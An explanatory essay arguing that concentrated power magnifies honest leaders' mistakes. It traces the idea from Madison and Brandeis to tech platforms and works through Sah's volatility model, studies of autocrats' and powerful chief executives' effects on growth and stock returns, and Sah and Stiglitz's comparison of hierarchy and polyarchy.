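# Concentrated Power, Leaders' Mistakes and Dominant Technology Platforms

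## The argument and where it came from

Power is concentrated when one person or body decides for many people who cannot easily refuse or leave. A national government has this kind of power over tax law, and the company behind a large social network has it over what users may post. Most writing on the subject deals with what a tyrant or a crook could do with such power. A second worry is that honest and able people also make mistakes, and the more any one of them decides, the more damage each mistake can do.

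People who worry about leaders' mistakes under concentrated power usually favor federalism and competition between firms. Under federalism, a constitution divides authority between a central government and regional governments that can set different policies. Both arrangements spread decisions among many people, and those affected can compare the results, copy what works, or leave. People developed this argument about governments and industrial trusts, and now also apply it to the largest technology companies, including the few that build the most capable AI systems.

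### The steps

1. Every leader makes mistakes. A mistake here means a decision that turns out harmful though its maker meant it to do good.
2. Concentrated power spreads each mistake to more people. A bad way of teaching reading in one town hurts that town's children, and the same method in a national curriculum hurts all of them.
3. Concentrated power also removes the rivals and comparisons that would expose the mistake. If every school uses the method, nobody can point to a school next door where children read better.
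4. Dividing power therefore limits the harm. Fewer people bear any one mistake, and somebody notices it sooner.

Few people would dispute that leaders make mistakes. The claim that mistakes spread further when power is concentrated is close to arithmetic, but a good decision at the center also reaches everyone. The economist Raaj Sah argued in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (1991) that dividing decisions among more people of the same ability can leave the average result unchanged and only make results vary less. In that case, dividing power lowers the risk of national disaster but also the chance of brilliant national success.

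The stronger claim, that people do better on average under divided power, depends on whether dividing power makes it easier to compare approaches and correct mistakes. That is an empirical question, because a central ruler can also run trials, learn from other countries and listen to critics, while rivals help only if they try different things and someone compares the results.

Correcting a bad decision also depends on how people respond to it. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman called the two main responses exit and voice. Exit means leaving, as when a family moves house or a shopper changes stores. Voice means staying and pressing for change through complaint, protest or a vote. Concentrated power makes exit hard by definition, but it does not always prevent voice. Citizens often press elected national governments for change.

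### Mistake and abuse

Abuse differs from a mistake in motive, because an abuser intends the harm or puts personal gain ahead of the people who will bear it. Audits, prosecutions and careful selection of leaders work fairly well against abuse but less well against mistakes, since an honest official has no wrongdoing to uncover and even the cleverest candidate lacks facts that nobody has told her. Putting better people in charge would therefore answer many other complaints about power, but not the argument about mistakes.

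The National Constitution Center's *Olmstead v. United States* describes how federal agents tapped a suspected bootlegger's phone lines without a warrant. The US Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 1928, and Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. In the passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013), he urged people to guard liberty most closely when a government's purposes are good, because the greatest dangers come from "men of zeal, well meaning but without understanding."

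The economist Milton Friedman started from a similar premise in his theory of how well-meant power turns into abuse. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), he allowed that the holders of power might start with good will and even stay uncorrupted, but predicted that their power would "attract and form men of a different stamp." The argument about mistakes would hold even if he were wrong about human nature.

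### From Madison to Friedman

James Madison argued for dividing power in newspaper essays published under the shared pen name Publius during the campaign to ratify the US Constitution. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), he described a "double security" in which the people divide their power between the state and national governments, and each government divides its share among separate departments. The two governments control each other, and each also controls itself. Madison was mainly concerned with abuses of power, such as usurpation and encroachment, and he relied on ambitious officials to resist one another. He gave less space to honest error, though in *The Federalist 10* (1787) he traced political division partly to the fallibility of human reason and warned that "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm."

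Madison, an early source for the argument, thought that a majority could oppress its neighbors more easily in a small republic, where fewer interests compete, and offered Rhode Island as his example. This makes him hard to cite in support of the view that smaller units are safer. The legal scholar Michael McConnell (2024), in *Why States Rather Than a Single Consolidated Nation?*, reads him as holding that the national government protects individual liberties better than the states do. If Madison was right, dividing a country into small pieces limits how many people each bad government can harm but makes bad governments more common.

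Brandeis applied the argument to business and put far more weight on mistakes. Richard Adelstein writes in *The Last Autonomist* that Brandeis's commitment to small scale covered production as well as government. In *Trusts and Efficiency* (1912), an article for Collier's Weekly, Brandeis argued that every line of business has a size of greatest efficiency, beyond which the drawbacks of size outweigh the advantages. Better organization can raise that size, he argued, but it cannot supply the chief executive's judgment, and there is a natural limit to what one executive can achieve. Part of his evidence was United States Steel, whose share of the country's steel ingots and castings fell from 65.7% in 1901 to 54.3% in 1910, even though it bought several important competitors during that time.

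Brandeis's best case study, in *Other People's Money* (1914), is the New Haven railroad system, which had taken control of 121 separate corporations. Its real managing directors were J. Pierpont Morgan, George F. Baker and William Rockefeller, and under them the railroad declined and suffered a run of wrecks. Morgan and Baker were each helping to direct 48 other corporations, and Rockefeller 37. Brandeis granted that all three had unusual ability, but he argued that an average businessman with time for one company would have done better, because nobody can do many things well at once.

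The New Haven example does not isolate overload as the cause, however. Brandeis also blamed the bankers' private interests and their habit of judging every decision by its effect on the stock price, which he thought could distort the judgment of even a well-meaning director. Overload and divided loyalty both played a part, and divided loyalty involved both mistakes and abuse. Brandeis was also a campaigner who chose examples that supported his case. He conceded that only experience could show the most efficient size for a given business.

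In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek argued that even a well-meaning leader with unlimited time would make mistakes, because the knowledge an economy depends on exists only as scattered and often contradictory pieces in the minds of separate people. One person knows of an idle machine, another of a ship that sails half empty. A planner cannot gather all this, partly because statistics lump together things that differ in place or quality, and partly because the facts keep changing. Hayek's argument covered large companies from the start, since he defined competition as planning by many separate persons and called monopoly the "halfway house" between competition and central planning. He also conceded, though later users of the argument tend to omit this, that well-chosen experts may be in the best position to command *scientific* knowledge,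 but somebody still has to choose them. His reasoning therefore applies most strongly to decisions that depend on local and passing circumstances, and less to questions like the safe dose of a drug.

Also in 1945, the philosopher Karl Popper published *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, which he had begun in New Zealand as his "war effort" against totalitarianism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. In it he blamed Plato for persuading people that the basic problem of politics is who should rule. The usual answer, "the wise" or "the best," is useless when such people are scarce or hard to identify. Popper asked instead how people can organize institutions so that "bad or incompetent rulers" cannot do too much damage.

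Popper wanted institutions that balance rulers' powers against other powers and, above all, let citizens dismiss a government without bloodshed. He argued that a bad policy people can still work peacefully to change is preferable to submission to a tyranny, however wise, but he did not claim that elected governments choose better policies than a benevolent tyrant would. This is a defense of voice, and it gives little reason to break a country into provinces, since a single central government can pass Popper's test if voters can throw it out. In *Popper's Open Society and Its Problems*, the philosopher Jeremy Shearmur (2023) objects that Popper counted on ordinary citizens to tell rulers what had gone wrong without making clear which institutions would let them do so, and he doubts that present-day democracies have such institutions.

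Friedman contributed the idea that people can limit a government's power by leaving its jurisdiction. If he disliked his town's schools or zoning, he wrote, he could move to another town, and although few people do, the possibility acts as a check. He had few alternatives if he disliked what Washington did. He understood that supporters of central programs see this as an advantage, because a policy nobody can avoid is more effective, whether it moves income from rich to poor or pursues some other public aim. He replied that the power to do good is also the power to do harm, and that those who hold power today may not hold it tomorrow. He made a related case for markets in *Friedman on Capitalism and Freedom*, arguing that competitive capitalism separates economic power from political power, so that one can offset the other. This depends on competition, because an economy controlled by a few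 firms offsets political power much less and creates a new concentration of power.

### From the state to large companies

Modern conservatives first used the argument against the state. David D'Amato's opinion piece in The Hill, *Break up big government*, is a typical example. D'Amato compares a variety of institutions to an investor's diversified portfolio and argues that centralization slows the discovery of errors, which is almost exactly the argument about mistakes. He mainly criticizes government and treats giant firms largely as its products.

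Others in the same tradition had not exempted business. In 1934 the Chicago economist Henry Simons wrote that monopoly "in all its forms" was the great enemy of democracy, and he included both giant corporations and trade unions, as the legal scholar Frank Pasquale recounts in *Tech Platforms and the Knowledge Problem* (2018). By the 1950s George Stigler and Aaron Director had displaced Simons's view at Chicago. They feared the state and the unions more than companies, and favored a hands-off antitrust policy.

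Both progressives and conservatives have revived the older view. Progressive reformers such as Lina Khan, who wrote a long critique of Amazon, and the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, want tougher antitrust enforcement. Leaders of the institute have also called for the breakup of Facebook. Pasquale calls this camp Jeffersonian and its opponents Hamiltonian, after the American founders who quarreled over central power; the Hamiltonians accept very large firms but want stronger rules for them. On the right, Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project argues in Townhall's *Concentrated Power Is Always and Everywhere a Dangerous Phenomenon* that conservatives who fear a powerful state should fear powerful corporations too. Much of his complaint is about abuse, such as Google steering searchers toward its own reviews. He also wants state governments to retaliate against companies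 that take political positions, which would expand the state power he agrees is dangerous.

These critics mostly have platforms in mind. A platform is a service that connects groups of users, such as buyers and sellers or writers and readers, and sets the rules between them. It is dominant when so many of the people its users need to reach are on it that few users can realistically leave, even if they dislike the rules. Pasquale points out that companies like Amazon and Google now police transactions and settle disputes, which governments used to do, and he calls their position "functional sovereignty." If he is right, Popper's question applies to these companies as much as to any government department.

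Hayek's reasoning applies less well to platforms. A company that has logged billions of transactions knows things about its customers that no planner in 1945 could have known, which weakens Hayek's reason for expecting mistakes. His reason still partly holds, because a record of past purchases does not capture everything a shopkeeper on the spot knows. Pasquale also thinks that platforms tend to overestimate how much automation can handle.

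### Divided and multiplied power

This argument assumes that splitting up power also splits up the harm each holder can do, which is not always true. Power is *divided* when each actor controls only a share of the stakes, as when ten provinces each run their own schools, but *multiplied* when each actor can harm everyone, as when ten laboratories each keep a virus that could start a pandemic.

Suppose, for illustration, that each actor has a 10% chance of making a grave mistake in a given year, independently of the others. With a single ruler over everyone, the chance of a general disaster is 10%. With ten rulers who each govern a tenth of the population, the chance that at least one errs is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but each mistake harms only a tenth of the people, and the chance that all ten err in the same year is one in ten billion. If each of the ten instead had the means to harm the whole population,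 the chance of a general disaster would be 65%, more than six times the chance under a single ruler.

The ten-billion figure assumes that rulers make their mistakes independently. If ten rulers trust the same bad adviser, they can all go wrong in the same year, and dividing power among them then gives little protection.

Brandeis included this condition in his best-known line on federalism, writing in 1932 that a state could try social and economic experiments "without risk to the rest of the country." That is true of many state laws, but not all. As McConnell notes, water pollution from Kentucky matters all the way to New Orleans, and California's ban on pork from pigs raised in ways Californians consider inhumane puts most of the cost on farmers and consumers elsewhere. James Wilson told the Pennsylvania ratifying convention in 1787 that matters whose effects extend beyond one state should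 belong to the national government.

The same market can contain both kinds of power. Pasquale describes two views of Facebook's decision to restrict outside developers' access to its users' data. Jeffersonians suspect a monopolist of hoarding data that future competitors would need. Hamiltonians see a sensible precaution, because apps had already harvested the records of tens of millions of people for Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, and data is hard to control once other companies hold it. Ten rival networks, each with its own members, would divide Facebook's power, but giving ten companies full copies of its records would multiply one part of that power, because a single careless firm could expose everybody's data.

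## Why fewer decision-makers mean wider swings in results

Sah used a comparison with investing to argue that divided power narrows the range of results. Economists have since looked for this effect in countries' growth records and large companies' share prices.

### Leaders as investment managers

Sah calls anyone with significant authority over a society a "preceptor", whether a political leader, a senior official or a planner. He calls a society more centralized when fewer preceptors share the authority. All preceptors make mistakes, some more than others, and people can only partly tell in advance which ones will make more. Their combined performance in one period helps determine the society's capital at the start of the next, including people's skills as well as machines and roads.

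Sah compares this to an investor who splits a fortune equally among several managers, picked at random from a pool. The managers work independently, and each earns a random return that is more likely to be high if the manager is able. Sah also assumes, for the moment, that the amount a manager handles doesn't affect performance, so two equally able managers with half the fortune each would do as well as one with all of it. Under these assumptions, the investor's average return is the same with one manager as with twenty-five.

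The number of managers does change the volatility, or how widely results swing around their average. With a single manager, the whole fortune depends on whether the investor happened to pick a good one. With twenty-five managers holding equal shares, one who loses half his share costs the investor 2% of the fortune, and one who doubles it adds only 4%. Diversification means splitting what is at stake among independent decision-makers so that no single mistake affects all of it.

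Diversification matters more when abilities differ widely, as Sah suspects they do among political leaders. By his reasoning, volatility differs most between an absolute dictatorship and a system that spreads authority among many people. He grants that a dictatorship may get a leader like Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore or Park Chung Hee of South Korea, whom many credit with their countries' rapid growth, but it may also get one like Idi Amin of Uganda.

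Sah made this case in words, but the arithmetic behind it is standard. The usual measure of volatility is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a single result and the average. If the standard deviation is *s* when one leader decides everything, it falls to *s* divided by the square root of *n* when *n* leaders each control an equal share and their results are independent. With *s* = 10, one leader gives a standard deviation of 10, four leaders give 5 and twenty-five give 2. The first few divisions of power reduce volatility the most. Going from one leader to four halves the standard deviation, and halving it again takes sixteen leaders.

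The formula assumes that leaders have equal shares of power. If one leader instead controls half and twenty-five others split the rest evenly, the standard deviation is about 5.1, roughly what four equal leaders would give. Counting offices can therefore badly overstate how far a country has divided its power.

### When leaders make the same mistake

The independence assumption is harder to satisfy. Leaders often share information, methods or suppliers, so their mistakes are correlated, meaning that many of them err together. The ten rulers who trust one bad adviser are an example, and AI models from different companies may share flaws.

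Let *r* be the correlation between any two leaders' results, where 0 means that the results are unrelated and 1 means that they always move together. To get the variance of the overall result (the square of its standard deviation), add up *n* terms of *s*², one for each leader, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*², one for each ordered pair of leaders, then divide the total by *n*². This simplifies to

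*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

With *s* = 10, *n* = 25 and *r* = 0.5, the variance is 100 × (0.5 + 0.02) = 52, and the standard deviation is about 7.2. This is about 28% lower than with a single leader. If the 25 leaders' errors were independent, the standard deviation would be 80% lower.

| Number of leaders | Independent (*r* = 0) | Slightly correlated (*r* = 0.1) | Strongly correlated (*r* = 0.5) |
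|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| 25 | 2 | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.2 | 7.1 |

Adding leaders shrinks only the second term in the brackets, so the standard deviation can never fall below *s* times the square root of *r*. A country with twenty-five provinces and a correlation of 0.5 would barely reduce its swings by creating more provinces. If those provinces took advice from different people and the correlation dropped to 0.1, the swings would fall by about half.

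### Ruin, and what the model leaves out

The model predicts volatility, not average performance. Averages are equal in the investment analogy because Sah set it up that way, and he explicitly does not claim that centralized and decentralized societies perform similarly on average in reality.

Volatility can hurt the average indirectly, though, if some losses are hard to recover from. Sah gives the example of a country whose credit rating collapses. Credit becomes extremely expensive for many periods, the country shelves planned projects, and its industry and banks suffer severe damage. In his model, a society's future performance drops sharply if its capital falls below a certain level. One bad dictator can push a society below that level within a few periods, and its performance then suffers long after the dictator has gone.

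As an invented example, suppose that results follow a bell curve with *s* = 10 and that ruin begins 15 points below the average. A single leader then causes ruin in about 6.7% of periods, and the chance of at least one ruin over ten independent periods is about 50%. With twenty-five leaders and a correlation of 0.5, those chances fall to about 1.9% and 17%. With twenty-five independent leaders, they are negligible. If ruin does lasting damage, the centralized country will fall behind over time even though its leaders are, on average, just as good.

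Even without a threshold, compounding makes large swings harmful to most societies. Suppose a single leader is equally likely to raise or cut a country's wealth by half in each period. After two periods, the four equally likely outcomes are 225%, 75%, 75% and 25% of the starting wealth. The average is still 100%, but three countries out of four are poorer than when they began. If each country instead had a great many independent leaders facing the same odds, and pooled and redivided its wealth after each period, nearly every country would finish close to 100%.

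Sah and Joseph Stiglitz also compared an organization in which a few managers appoint most of the successors with one in which each manager appoints his or her own. When a few managers fill many posts, how well or badly they choose people affects the whole organization, so the quality of staff swings more widely. If each extra good manager adds less output than the one before, those wider swings also lower expected output.

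Wider swings in results can also raise the average payoff when a big success gains far more than a big failure loses, as in a search for one breakthrough product. Someone who uses Sah's model to argue for dividing power therefore has to show that, in the case at hand, the bad extremes do more harm than the good ones do good.

### Two defenses of centralization

Defenders of centralized authority have long replied that a single center can coordinate work and achieve economies of scale. Lenin hoped to make society "a single office and a single factory," and Soviet planners defended collective farming partly by arguing that one authority could allocate tractors and labor better than thousands of peasants could. They expected these gains to outweigh the loss of incentives.

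Sah accepts that such gains may exist. Part of his answer is the ruin threshold, since a country can enjoy large economies of scale for years and still lose them all to one very bad leader. He also points out that people coordinate through imperfect communication, so beyond some point more coordination spreads more errors. Coordination also causes delay, because each decision has to wait for others, and delay probably does more harm when conditions change quickly.

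This answer shows that coordination has drawbacks, but not how they compare with the benefits. Sah's argument therefore implies a limit to centralization but doesn't establish where it is. Coordination may bring large benefits and modest drawbacks for a national power grid, while the reverse is probably true for the choice of crops on a particular hillside.

Another defense is that a society with few leaders will choose them more carefully. Imperial China selected its officials this way for more than two thousand years, using elaborate examinations that emperors sometimes supervised in person. Britain also used rigorous selection to staff the very small civil services that ruled its colonies, and many former colonies kept the system.

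Sah thinks selecting leaders by merit is obviously better than bribery or nepotism, but he doubts that it is enough. Once candidates understand an examination, more of them pass because they could afford coaching. Selection systems also change more slowly than the qualities a society needs in its leaders, and nobody can fully foresee those qualities. A larger group of leaders is more likely to include some with the abilities that turn out to matter, which helps protect a society when its selection standards are outdated.

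The formula gives a rough idea of how good selection would have to be. To reduce one leader's swings to those of twenty-five independent leaders, an examination would have to remove 80% of the spread in results. To match twenty-five leaders with a correlation of 0.5, it would have to remove only 28%. Careful selection is therefore a much better substitute for divided power when the leaders sharing that power would tend to think alike. It could also raise the average result, which diversification alone cannot do.

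### Growth under autocrats and democrats

People often cite South Korea and Singapore as evidence that poor countries need a strong central authority to develop. Sah replied in 1991, without offering statistics, that most developing countries had had highly centralized governments since the Second World War, and that nearly all the other centralized countries had performed poorly. He thought the same reasoning might explain why the Soviet economy looked so impressive in some periods but disappointed over the long run.

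This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a model that predicts both triumphs and disasters fits any single country's history. Only a comparison across many countries can test the model. Sah's summary, a handful of successes among many failures, also looks more like a lower average for dictatorships than wider swings around the same average as other governments.

A decade later, Almeida and Ferreira (2002) tested Sah's conjecture in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*. They found that growth rates vary more under autocracy, both between countries and within the same country over time, as do some measures of government policy. The best and worst growth records were both more likely to belong to autocracies. This pattern most clearly separates Sah's prediction from the simpler claim that dictators are bad for growth.

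*Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth*, an Econlib blog post, reports that in that research the variance of growth was 4.5 times as large in dictatorships as in democracies, which makes the standard deviation about 2.1 times as large. Under the formula for independent leaders, replacing a group of four or five decision-makers with one would increase the variance by about that much. The post's author suspects that the Communist bloc's growth figures were bogus and argues that correcting them would make the dictatorships look even more volatile.

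Comparing autocracies with democracies cannot show that concentrated power causes wider swings in results. Autocracies are often poorer, and some depend on one or two commodities with volatile prices. Economic trouble can also topple a government, so volatility may partly determine what kind of regime a country has.

When a government loses power during a recession, researchers learn little about its leader's ability, because the recession may have brought the leader down. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) partly avoids this problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, such as a heart attack or a plane crash, because the timing of these deaths doesn't depend on the growth rate. Of 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 77 died this way, and 57 of these deaths had enough data around them to study. The paper excludes assassinations,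 which may have economic causes.

For each death they compared average growth in the five years before it with average growth in the five years after, and left out the year of the death itself. Growth always changes somewhat from one five-year stretch to the next, so they checked whether it changed by more than usual when a leader died. It did. The variance of these changes was 31% higher than random fluctuation alone would produce. Take *J* as the ratio of the actual variance to the ordinary one, *T* as the length of each stretch in years and σ as the standard deviation of yearly growth. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, the effect on growth of a leader one standard deviation better than average is

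θ = σ√((*J* − 1)/*T*).

With σ at 6 percentage points, *T* = 5 and *J* = 1.312, this gives about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. Over a decade, that would make a country about 16% richer.

On average, growth was only 0.1 percentage points lower after the deaths than before. Each death replaced a leader with another from the same pool, who was as likely to be worse as better. This matches Sah's investor, who sees wide swings around an unchanged average.

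Jones and Olken estimate the effect at 2.1 percentage points of growth a year for autocrats and could detect none for democratic leaders. Among autocrats, it was stronger where there were no political parties, and where there was no legislature. Inflation also changed after autocrats died but not after democratic leaders died. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% after his death in 1976. In Mozambique, output shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after his death.

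The findings held up under several checks. When Jones and Olken reran the test as if each leader had died five or six years earlier, the unusual changes in growth disappeared. Growth also did not predict the deaths. The leaders who died were about eight years older than the typical leader in office but similar in most other ways. The comparison between regimes remains a weakness, because autocracies differ from democracies in how they choose and remove leaders as well as in how much those leaders can decide. The results for legislatures and parties suggest that the amount of power explains the difference, but they come from small numbers of deaths. Oddly, the poorest countries showed no leader effects, and Jones and Olken speculate that some of those states are too weak for anyone to steer.

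The most recent evidence comes from *Electing for stability* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025), which measures how much each country's yearly growth varied within each decade from the 1960s to the 2010s. It compares stable democracies, defined as countries that stayed democratic for the whole decade, with all other countries. The sample covers 98 countries for the 1960s and about 150 from the 1990s on.

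The democracies had steadier growth in every decade, with a standard deviation 1.1 to 3.4 percentage points lower before adjustment. Adjusting for religion, legal origin, geography, climate and population density, using a statistical method that selects the most relevant of these, reduced the gap to between 0.5 and 2.5 points. The remaining gap was half of the typical spread in volatility between countries in the 1960s, and between 0.19 and 0.54 of it in later decades.

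Stable countries may be more likely to become democracies, so Millemaci and colleagues also tried to isolate the part of a country's democracy that comes from its distant past. Jonathan Schulz argues that the medieval Church's marriage rules broke up large kin networks and so helped participatory government develop. Drawing on his research, Millemaci and colleagues used exposure to the Church as a stand-in for democracy and found larger effects, from 2 to 9.4 percentage points. The 9.4-point estimate, for the 1990s, is one and a half times the whole spread in volatility between countries in that decade, which is hard to believe. The Church's rules could also have made economies more stable in ways unrelated to democracy.

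The results weaken when Millemaci and colleagues leave out high-income countries. Every estimate based on Church exposure still shows democracies as steadier, but only those for the 1980s and 1990s are statistically reliable at the usual 5% level. The simpler method gives reliable results for four of the six decades. Part of the apparent effect of democracy may therefore be due to wealth. Millemaci and colleagues also analyzed the part of each year's growth that the previous three years did not predict, which is closer to real uncertainty, and found a similar but perhaps slightly weaker pattern.

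The comparison is also a limited test of Sah's argument. He mentioned the contrast between a decentralized federal system like the American one and a more centralized one like the French, but a study that sorts countries only into democracies and non-democracies puts both in the same group. Voters can dismiss a bad government under either system, as Popper wanted. The evidence supports the claim that unconstrained rulers produce wide swings, but it is much less useful for deciding how decentralized a democracy should be.

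### Good and bad leaders are hard to tell apart

Easterly and Pennings (2020) found in *Leader Value Added* that, even if leaders matter this much, it is usually not possible to say which ones were good. They studied 646 leaders who had held office for at least three years between 1951 and 2014, and could distinguish the effect on growth from zero for only 44 of them. The effect was positive for 26 and negative for 18. Autocrats were not overrepresented among the 44, since democratic leaders made up 36% of that group and 27% of the full sample.

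Easterly and Pennings adapted a method used to estimate how much each teacher adds to pupils' test scores. They compared growth under each leader with growth elsewhere in the region in the same years and with growth under other leaders of the same country. Then they shrank the result toward zero, and shrank it more when the data were noisier. Average growth during a leader's time in office is a nearly useless measure of that leader's effect. In their simulations, it missed the true effect by 3.2 percentage points on average, while assuming that every leader had no effect missed by only 1.5. Their own method reduced the error to 1.3 points, so even the best available technique is only slightly more accurate than assuming that leaders have no effect.

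Leaders' effects on growth can vary more in autocracies even if we can't tell which individual leaders helped or hurt growth. Easterly and Pennings estimate that the standard deviation of leaders' effects on yearly growth is 1.35 percentage points in autocracies and 1.04 in established democracies. But the random yearly fluctuations that make individual leaders' effects hard to detect are also larger in autocracies, at about 5.0 points compared with 2.6 in democracies.

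A simplified version of their formula shows why the noise wins. Leave out long-run differences between countries, and the share of a leader's growth record that reflects the leader rather than luck is

*a*²/(*a*² + *e*²/*T*),

where *a* is the spread in leader quality, *e* is the noise and *T* is the number of years in office. For a six-year term this comes to about 30% in an autocracy and 49% in a democracy. Autocrats differ more from one another, but their records reveal less about them. In a simulation with noise of 1 point instead of 5, Easterly and Pennings could pick out 40% of leaders rather than 7%.

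All three of the leaders Sah named stand out. Lee Kuan Yew added an estimated 2.1 percentage points a year to Singapore's growth and Park Chung Hee added 1.8 to South Korea's, while Idi Amin reduced Uganda's by 2.7. Deng Xiaoping, whom many people regard as one of the best dictators for growth, ranks 186th, and his estimated effect cannot be distinguished from zero, because China's growth was very noisy and was high under most of its other leaders. Easterly and Pennings concede that their method underestimates the effect of a leader like Deng, who may have changed his country permanently.

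Their results weaken the argument in other places. The gap between 1.35 for autocracies and 1.04 for democracies is too small to be statistically reliable. It also implies that democratic leaders vary about three quarters as much as autocrats do, whereas Jones and Olken could detect no effect of democratic leaders at all. By a rough calculation, the variances of leader quality, country trends and yearly noise add up to about 27 for autocracies and 8 for democracies. Differences in leader quality account for only about 4% of that gap, and nearly all the rest is yearly noise.

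Some of that noise comes from causes other than leaders' mistakes, such as wars, commodity prices and bad statistics, some of them manipulated by autocracies. But Easterly and Pennings give each leader one fixed effect for the whole term, so if a ruler makes a disastrous decision and reverses it two years later, the slump and the recovery both count as luck. We can't tell from these data whether rulers' own mistakes make up a large or small part of the noise. Leader quality matters more over longer periods because luck averages out. Over ten years under the same autocrat, leader quality and luck matter almost equally.

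Leaders are hard to judge even in hindsight, which also supports Sah's doubts about selecting them by merit. If researchers with decades of growth data cannot tell most good leaders from bad ones, a committee choosing in advance knows even less about how its candidates will affect growth.

### Powerful chief executives

Companies allow a closer test, because researchers can compare hundreds of them under the same laws. In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005) applied Sah's conjecture to 336 large American firms between 1992 and 1999. They expected a chief executive who can overrule everyone to make both very good and very bad decisions more often, since nobody forces a compromise. Their argument is about mistakes and does not require bad intentions.

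The study used three signs of a chief executive's power. The first was whether the chief executive had founded the company, which was true in 9% of cases. The second was whether the chief executive was the only company executive on the board (29%), since other executives on the board would probably share in the big decisions. The third was whether the chief executive also held the other top titles, such as chairman and president (41%).

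Founders made the clearest difference. Monthly stock returns were about 22% more volatile over time in companies that a founder still ran, as Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta. Each of the three signs of power was also associated with swings in return on assets, a measure of profitability, that were 26% to 40% larger than average. Adams and colleagues then ranked the firms by all three signs together. Average market-adjusted stock returns were spread about twice as widely among the fifth of firms with the most powerful chief executives as among the fifth with the least powerful. The most powerful fifth included both the best performers and the worst.

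Powerful chief executives were linked to more volatile stock returns almost entirely in industries where managers have wide discretion, such as industrial machinery. In industries where managers have little discretion, such as petroleum products, the chief executive's power made almost no difference to volatility. This supports the explanation that concentrated power causes the wider swings. If powerful chief executives merely happened to work at unstable companies, there would be less reason for the pattern to depend on how much a manager can decide.

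Causation might still run backward, since a company in turmoil may hand more power to its boss. Adams and colleagues found that extreme results became more likely after a chief executive became the only insider on the board, while extreme results did not lead to more such boards. They also estimated the effect of having a founder in charge using facts that a company's recent performance could not have changed, namely how many founders it had and whether they had died before 1992. This estimate was four times the earlier one and nearly equal to the average volatility of the whole sample, so its direction is more reliable than its size.

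Companies with powerful chief executives did not perform worse on average, and those run by founders were more profitable. Adams and colleagues concluded, as Sah's model implies, that diluting a chief executive's power makes both disasters and spectacular successes less likely. But their sample included only firms large enough to make the 1998 Fortune 500. A company that a powerful founder had wrecked in 1994 would be missing, so the sample probably understates both the volatility and the damage.

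Later research casts doubt on how much chief executives matter. In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) developed a test of whether results differ between leaders by more than chance would produce, and applied it to politics, business and sports. They found clear effects of political leaders, particularly outside democracies, but little evidence that chief executives influence their firms' performance. Arturo Bris and Maryam Zargari studied 3,692 chief executives at 2,103 firms around the world. They attributed about 2% of the variability in stock returns to the chief executive, compared with 11% to global conditions and 4% to the country, according to a 2021 report in the trade publication Board Agenda.

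These findings can be reconciled with the 2005 results because both later studies looked for chief executives whose firms do consistently better or worse. If a chief executive makes a brilliant acquisition one year and a terrible one the next, the company has average results overall, but its performance is very volatile. The later work suggests that most chief executives, most of the time, have less room to do good or harm than autocrats have, and that Sah's effect should be strongest at firms where a founder dominates and the industry gives executives many choices.

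There is also evidence that concentrated power helps in a crisis. Zheng (2022), in *Powerful CEOs in uncertain times*, studied 2,732 American public companies from 1999 to 2020 and counted chief executives as powerful mainly if they also chaired the board. When uncertainty in an industry rose, boards became less likely to dismiss powerful chief executives than weaker ones. The powerful executives' companies did not suffer and their pay advantage did not grow, which suggests they were not simply using their power to keep their jobs. During the coronavirus stock market crash, between February 20 and March 20, 2020, companies with powerful chief executives had returns 2.8% higher than the others. Zheng found no such gap in the same weeks of 2019.

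One month of good results doesn't show that powerful leaders do better on average, because under Sah's model they would sometimes do much better by chance. It would take many crises to show a better average. Zheng also notes contrary research by other economists, which found that share prices did better after the sudden death of a powerful chief executive than after that of a less powerful one.

Zheng's explanation is a more serious challenge to the case for dividing power. The advantage in keeping their jobs appeared at companies whose directors were busy with other boards, which suggests that a chief executive who need not wait for them can act faster. Sah counted delay against centralization because coordinating many decisions through one center takes time. Inside a company, however, dividing authority causes delay, because the chief executive and the board have to agree before acting.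 Sah's investment managers each invest a separate share of the fortune without needing one another's consent, so adding managers steadies the result without slowing anyone down. Directors who must approve the same decision can catch one another's mistakes, but they also delay it, and the company still makes only one decision.

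## Group approval or independent choice: which mistakes each lets through

When several people judge the same proposal, as company directors do, more bad ideas go ahead if any one of them can approve it alone, and more good ideas are rejected if everyone has to agree.

### Two evaluators and two kinds of mistake

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) presents a simple model of an organization that considers many projects, some of which would make money and some of which would lose it. The people who judge them have incomplete information, so they sometimes accept a bad project and sometimes reject a good one.

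Sah and Stiglitz compare a hierarchy with a polyarchy. In the hierarchy, a lower bureau examines every project and sends the ones it likes to a higher bureau, and a project goes ahead only if both approve. In the polyarchy, each project arrives at one of two independent firms. If that firm rejects it, the other considers it, and the project goes ahead if either firm accepts it. The hierarchy stands roughly for a bureaucratic economy and the polyarchy for a market. An inventor rejected by one firm can try another, but if a single bureau decides for everyone, its rejection is final.

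Suppose one evaluator accepts a project with probability *p*. The hierarchy accepts it with probability *p* × *p*, or *p*². In the polyarchy, the first firm accepts it with probability *p*, and if it doesn't, the second firm accepts it with probability *p*. The total is *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*, or 2*p* − *p*². This is larger than *p*² unless *p* is 0 or 1, so a polyarchy accepts more projects, both good and bad.

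Suppose two evaluators each accept a good project with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3. The hierarchy accepts 64% of the good projects and 9% of the bad ones. The polyarchy accepts 96% of the good projects and 51% of the bad ones.

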